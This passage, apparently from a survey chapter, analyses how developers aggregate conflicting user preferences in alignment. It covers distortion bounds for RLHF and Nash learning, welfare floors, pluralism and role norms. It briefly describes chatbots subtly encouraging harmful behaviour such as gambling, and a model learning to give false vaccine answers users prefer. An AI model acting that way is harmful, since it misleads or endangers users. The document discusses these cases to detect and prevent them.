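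But a developer that checks 100 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five false alarms even if the update affects nobody. It also can't check groups it hasn't recorded. A breakdown by age, country and language would not have revealed that a model treated people differently if they liked red.

None of these comparisons detects harm that users like, so a developer needs evidence besides approval. It can read a random sample of conversations, but finding rare problems requires a large sample. If 2% of conversations are harmful, reading about 150 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.07% are harmful, the same chance requires reading about 4,300.

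AI judges can read far more conversations than people can. Where users' settings allow it, OpenAI uses them to search past ChatGPT conversations for people who become more upset or discouraged as they talk. But a user's mood can worsen for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and a gambler may stay cheerful while the chatbot encourages them to gamble. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, AI judges recognised open encouragement of harmful behaviour but often missed subtler nudges in conversations about bookings and personal decisions.

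## Choosing one behaviour for people who disagree

A developer who knows which users an update harms still has to decide whether to release it. Developers also have to choose defaults for people they know nothing about, and some behaviour, such as what a model refuses to do, can't easily vary between users. Better estimates of what individuals want don't settle these choices, because the developer also needs a rule for weighing one person's loss against another's gain. The available rules rest on different assumptions about people and require different data.

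### The argument for average utility

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 imagined a planner choosing between lotteries on behalf of a society. (A language model's policy is a lottery over responses, so the argument carries over easily.) Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the planner does the same, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in the society is. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use his theorem to justify considering only weighted sums. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, the planner's utility W must have the form

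W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is the weight on it, and so on, apart from a constant that affects no choice. Since the planner may not care about anything that nobody else cares about, W can depend only on the individual utilities. And since everyone judges lotteries by expected utility, a half-and-half mixture of two lotteries must put W, like each person's utility, halfway between its values for the two. Only a weighted sum behaves this way for every mixture.

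The theorem leaves the weights open because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices but gives them ten times the influence on an unweighted sum. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant raised average utility by 1.2 units, because the poorer 20% of students gained 10 and the richer 80% lost 1. If the developer rescaled the utilities so that every student had 1 unit at stake, the average would change by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, and the developer would leave the grant out. Most people would find the first calculation more sensible, but they would be relying on what they know about the cost of college, not on the students' choices.

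Comparison data can't supply the missing scale. If people differ in how consistently they choose, the Bradley–Terry formula for one person becomes

P(picks A) = σ(β × (u(A) − u(B)))

where β measures that person's consistency. Someone who picks A 88% of the time has a product of 2. The utility gap could be 2 for a person with a β of 1, or 10 for a distracted person with a β of 0.2. Even unlimited answers from the same person reveal only the product, so the data measure the strength of a preference relative to that person's own noise. A developer who reads a fitted gap as a utility gap is assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

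### How much average utility a developer can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average utility a developer can still lose by collecting only comparisons when that assumption holds and everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy a method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, given unlimited data. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 3 that for some populations it achieves only a third of the possible average.

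The result depends on β, now the same for everyone, which the literature calls the temperature. (The penalty weight in RLHF has the same symbol but is unrelated.) At a temperature of 5, a person with the largest possible preference, a gap of 1, picks their favourite 99.3% of the time, and a person with a gap of 0.1 picks it 62% of the time. Gölz and his co-authors prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

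(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At a temperature of 5, this is about 2.53. The loss comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A gap of 0.01 raises the pick rate by about 1.25 percentage points. A gap of 1 raises it by 49 points, or about 0.49 points per 0.01 of gap. Slight preferences therefore count about 2.5 times as much per unit of utility as the strongest ones.

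The proof uses a population in which this matters as much as possible. Suppose 4.8% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95.2% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.02. At a temperature of 5, the two groups' choices cancel out, and each response wins half of its comparisons with any other. A has an average utility of 0.048, while each other response has 0.019. But the comparisons don't distinguish A from the rest, so a developer choosing among a hundred responses would almost certainly choose a worse one.

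The table shows what Gölz and colleagues prove about two training methods at this temperature. The second method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model to win comparisons rather than earn a high score.

| | Distortion if the policy can be anything | Distortion if the policy must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between 2.5 and 6.4 | no comparable limit; can grow exponentially with temperature |
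| Nash learning | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF in their model. Staying close to the starting model can hurt RLHF. For example, suppose that 97% of users value response C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 3% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. A's average utility is 0.194 and B's is 0.03. But B wins 3.6% of comparisons against C and A wins only 3.2%, because the minority nearly always picks B over C. If C appears in the data hundreds of times as often as A or B, the reward model scores B above A, although A would win 71% of direct comparisons between them. This does little harm if the policy can write C, the best response. But if the starting model almost never writes C and the developer limits how far the policy can move, training favours B over A, even though A's average utility is about 6.5 times as high.

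That example requires the compared responses to come from a very different source than the model being trained. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch. It finds that when the two sources match, the distortion of RLHF with capped rewards grows only in proportion to the temperature, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. A developer can therefore avoid the worst losses by having raters compare responses that the model itself tends to write.

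A worst-case bound covers every population that fits the assumptions, but it doesn't predict the loss for real users. Few real populations resemble one in which 95% of people hardly care what they get. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If utilities ran from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the averages of 0.048 and 0.019 would become 1.048 and 1.019, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.03, although nobody would be better or worse off. A distortion of 2.5 therefore doesn't mean that users are getting 40% of what they could have. Distortion is most useful for comparing methods under the same assumptions.

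### Nash learning, step by step

A reward model has to place all responses on one scale, so it cannot represent majority preferences that form a cycle. Nash learning avoids this by working with the comparisons themselves:

1. The developer fits a model that takes two responses to a prompt and predicts what share of people prefer the first.
2. Two policies play a game in which each writes a response. A policy's payoff is the share of people who prefer its response minus the share who prefer its opponent's.
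3. The developer looks for the policy that does best against its most effective opponent. In practice, a language model approaches this by training against versions of itself, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The game treats both players alike, so the policy that solves it wins at least half the time, on average, against any allowed opponent. In the Condorcet cycle, where two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a policy that always wrote A would lose to one that always wrote C. The solution is to write each response a third of the time. Voting theorists call this kind of solution a maximal lottery and have known of it since the 1960s.

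The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. At a temperature of 5, a response that wins half its comparisons has at least 1/2.53 of its rival's average utility, so the Nash policy has at least 1/2.53 of the highest average utility. Unlike RLHF's guarantee, this guarantee doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, provided that every pair appears.

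Nash learning does not protect minorities, though. If one response beats every other by even 51 to 49, the unpenalised solution is to write it every time. In the Pell Grant example, suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, the poorer students value the grant answer at 1 and the other answer at 0, while the richer students value the grant answer at 0 and the other at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, which matches the students' earlier choices, the grant answer loses 58% of comparisons, so Nash learning never writes it. Average utility is then 0.08, whereas always writing the grant answer would give 0.20. The loss is a factor of 2.5, well within the guaranteed factor of 5.

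The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to groups by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations of membership, and most would have too little data to train a separate model. The paper's method instead learns one policy that meets the same bound for every listed group, and the data it needs grows only slowly with the number of groups.

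In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under the new method. This means the best fixed mixture for that group would have raised its average utility by 28% and 8% respectively. The new method requires the developer to know which groups each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that if group membership reveals nothing about preferences, the worst case is no better than before.

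### Protecting the people who lose most

Someone can accept a common scale of utility and still object to choosing responses by their average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but many people would choose the first. Nash welfare, a rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them, also favours the first because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

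Two other rules choose a policy based on the user type it serves worst. Max-min chooses the policy that gives the worst-off type the highest reward. Min-max regret chooses the policy that makes the largest regret of any type as small as possible, where regret is the gap between the reward from a type's favourite response and the reward it actually gets. Chidambaram and colleagues use min-max regret to combine the separate models they train for different types. Shirali's example of three user types who prefer long, short and medium summaries shows how much the rules' choices can differ.

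| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 4 |
| Always medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 3 |
| Short or long, at random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 2 |

The medium summary is best under max-min. Under min-max regret, the best policy is a coin toss between short and long summaries. The coin toss does no better on average than always writing short summaries, and no worse, even though always writing short summaries gives type 1 nothing.

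The proof by Shirali and colleagues in favour of weighted sums seems to exclude both rules, because it requires a rule to keep the same ranking when all of one person's rewards rise by the same amount.

The table shows how max-min fails this test. Suppose type 3 gets 2 more units from every summary, perhaps because these users are easily pleased. Their choices would be the same, because the gaps between summaries would not change. But type 3 would no longer be the worst-off type, and max-min would switch from medium summaries to the coin toss. The developer could not tell from any comparison which of the two policies is right.

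But the proof covers only rules that score a response using people's rewards for that response alone. Min-max regret also uses each type's reward for its favourite response, so the extra 2 units cancel out and the rule still chooses the coin toss. Like Borda count, it is therefore outside the proof's scope. Max-min can also be outside that scope if the developer measures each person's reward from a fixed reference point, such as the response the old model would have given. Choosing the reference point is then an ethical decision, because it determines who counts as badly off.

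The proof also assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If one type's rewards were twice as large and its choices twice as noisy, the data would look the same, but the ranking by average reward could change. Without that assumption, the argument that Shirali and his co-authors use against max-min would also count against the average. Their result is a good reason to distrust max-min when the only data are comparisons, but a weaker reason to think that the average is fair.

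As a compromise, Wojtowicz and his co-authors propose maximising average welfare subject to a floor under each person's welfare. They measure each person's welfare relative to what that person would get if the model chose at random between two responses. They show that the best policy under such floors also maximises a weighted sum of welfare, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Raising the floor as high as possible gives max-min.

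A test on 2,387 people from the Community Alignment dataset reduced each response to 15 features and fitted weights to each person's choices. Maximising average welfare, ordinary RLHF and following a randomly chosen person all left some people worse off than choosing a response at random would have. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered the average, mostly because of the protection given to a small number of people. It would be worth checking who those people are before accepting that loss. Some may have unusual values, but careless clicking would also produce odd fitted weights, and the floor would then protect noise.

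### What the record of who chose adds

To calculate an average, a floor or a regret, the developer needs estimates of what different people want, so it has to record who made each choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this record also expands what ordinary RLHF can learn. If the developer can weight each person's labels separately for each comparison, RLHF can learn any weighted average of people's preferences. If every person's labels must count equally, RLHF can exactly match at most one set of preferences, however the developer changes the mix of comparisons.

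In the earlier population with opposing tastes, half of users had preference weights of 2 for detail and −1 for warmth, and the other half had weights of 0 and 1, so the average user liked detail and was neutral about warmth. If two responses are equally warm but one is a unit more detailed, the first half pick the detailed response 88% of the time and the second half pick it 50% of the time, which pools to 69%. A person with the average preferences would pick it 73% of the time. Giving the first half's labels 61% of the total weight produces that figure. For two responses that differ only in warmth, weighting the labels equally already gives the right answer of 50%. The developer therefore has to change how the labels are weighted from one comparison to the next, which is impossible without knowing who gave each label.

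But to find these weights, the developer must already have estimated everyone's preferences, and could average those estimates instead. The theorem is more useful for measuring how much is lost through anonymity than as a training method. It also assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, which is doubtful for open-ended text.

According to the same paper, when the training comparisons match the choices the deployed model will face, an anonymously trained model affects each person's welfare exactly as if it picked a rater at random for every prompt and followed that rater's choice. This holds only if the model chooses between responses at the rates the reward model predicts. A developer who optimises harder, as with the penalty weight of 0.2 in the career example, gets something much closer to majority rule.

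### Giving more than one answer

A developer may be able to avoid choosing a single answer. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and co-authors distinguished three forms of pluralism for language models. An Overton-pluralistic model (after the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable) presents the range of reasonable answers. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population would.

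A religious user and a secular user might both write that they are struggling with a loss. An Overton-pluralistic reply might mention both prayer and a bereavement group. A steerable model would talk about faith if the user had said it mattered to them. A distributionally pluralistic model would mention faith in some conversations but not others, regardless of who was asking.

Matching the population's split in preferences satisfies fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. If 75% of people prefer the brisk answer, always giving it satisfies 75% of them. Giving each answer at the rate at which people prefer it satisfies only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%. But matching sometimes gives people in the minority what they want, and it keeps the model's output from becoming uniform across millions of conversations. Halpern and colleagues think this variety could be especially valuable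 in creative work. It is harder to defend in the Pell Grant case, where mentioning financial aid only one time in five would leave most of the students who need it uninformed.

Overton pluralism also has practical limits. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and covering them all makes replies longer. Raters already disagree about length more than anything else.

Another option is to write several responses and let the user pick. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how well a set of k responses can do against any rival policy that offers one. They count a success when the user likes at least one of the k as much as the rival's response. The best success rate that any method can guarantee is

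k / (k + 1)

which is 50% for one response, 67% for two, 80% for four and 90% for nine. The reason is easiest to see when the rival draws from the same policy. There are then k + 1 responses in all, each equally likely to be the user's favourite, and k of them belong to the set.

Drawing several responses from a model trained in the usual way may not help. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, Nash learning produces a model that always writes A, and nine copies of A please no more people than one. Cai and Zheng propose training with k + 1 players instead of two, where each player wins only if a person prefers its response to all the others. A player then gains less by copying the majority's favourite, because other players are already writing it, so the model keeps producing varied responses.

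The theorem assumes that reading the answers takes no effort. Few people want to read nine answers to an everyday question, and a user may not recognise the best answer when they see it. The researchers suggest that a small model could choose on the user's behalf, but the developer would still need to predict that user's preference.

Asking the user a question is often simpler. Suppose a wrong default bothers a user ten times as much as answering a question does. Asking then helps on average if more than 10% of users would dislike the default, so it is worthwhile at 40% but not at 5%. Asking works well for length or tone, which people can judge for themselves. It works less well when the user doesn't know what is at stake, as with a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant.

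### Agreeing on standards instead of adding up preferences

All of these rules assume that raters are entitled to a say in how the model behaves, but developers may have other reasons for asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment to more cases, raters who supply evidence about some question, and raters who have the authority to decide how a model should behave. A developer can reasonably treat disagreement as noise if raters only extend the designers' judgment, but a dissenting answer is more like a vote if they have authority. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a developer should check whether ratings reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

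Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against adding people's preferences together. They think an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. They argue that a sum of stated preferences may reflect neither people's welfare nor what they would accept as legitimate, that people use AI for too many different purposes for one total to make sense, and that adding up preferences rewards people for misreporting them. On their view, society should have many AI systems that follow different norms, instead of one aligned with humanity's combined preferences.

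The Pell Grant example shows why this position is appealing. Most of the company's customers would rather not read about the grant. Yet many would probably agree that a college adviser should tell students about aid they might qualify for, because they know what advisers are for and can imagine needing one. The company would learn this by asking customers what an adviser should do, but not by asking them to pick an answer.

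The most obvious reply is that people disagree about norms too. In the CoVal dataset, for example, people's criteria conflicted over whether an answer about polygyny should mention religion. If negotiation doesn't resolve the conflict, people have to vote or someone has to decide. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about the written constitutions that some developers use. A constitution comes from combining people's preferences about principles, and someone still has to use discretion when those principles conflict.

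Defenders of voting also argue that developers have tried few voting rules. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that developers mostly use plurality voting when annotators disagree about a label, although social choice theory offers many other rules, including some that return several winners or a full distribution.

Wojtowicz and his co-authors partly answer the objection about misreporting. They prove that nobody can gain by lying if the developer settles each question with a separate vote in which extra support for an option never hurts it. Exaggeration achieves nothing because the vote ignores how strongly people feel. But for the same reason, a nearly indifferent majority can impose a large loss on a minority. By contrast, when raters choose noisily and the developer fits the usual model, a rater can gain influence by pretending to have firmer preferences.

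Role norms are most convincing where a role already exists. Doctors, teachers and financial advisers have duties that people worked out over a long time, and a developer can borrow from those duties. A general-purpose assistant has no such history. "Be a good assistant" doesn't determine how long an answer should be or whether it should include a joke, and on such questions a developer will probably still have to count preferences.

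### Limits on personalization

A collective choice may remain even if a model could serve each user perfectly. Shirali and colleagues point out that a single policy can be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

On matters of fact, people can prefer an answer because it is wrong. The PRISM participant who dismissed accurate statements about vaccines as propaganda would have rated a false answer more highly. A model that learned this preference would leave the participant without the information they needed to decide about vaccination. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that personalization can narrow the information people get and reinforce what they already believe. A developer can reduce this risk by letting users adjust features of a model's explanation, such as its length, tone or starting point, but not its account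 of the evidence.

This division is less clear in practice. Many questions mix facts with values, experts are sometimes wrong, and true statements can mislead through what they emphasise. A fixed standard also gives the developer considerable power over what people read. The case for a fixed standard is therefore strongest where evidence is plentiful and a mistake would do serious harm, and weak on contested political questions.

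Harm to others raises a different problem, because the response affects people besides the user. Someone who wants help sabotaging a reactor's safety controls may have a strong and consistent preference, and a personalised reward model would capture it accurately. But that user's data doesn't include the preferences of people living near the reactor. An average of utility could in principle include them, but only if the developer averaged over everyone affected by a response, not just users. In practice, developers handle such cases with rules that apply to every user.

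Most cases are milder than sabotage. A user may want a harsh message to a colleague, a flattering reference for a poor employee or a one-sided post about a neighbour. If the assistant refused all of these requests, it would be useless for ordinary disagreements, but granting them all would ignore the other people they affect. Wojtowicz and his co-authors note that whoever sets the weights and floors in their framework gains power over everyone else. They add that developers already set such weights in ordinary RLHF when they choose whom to hire as raters.
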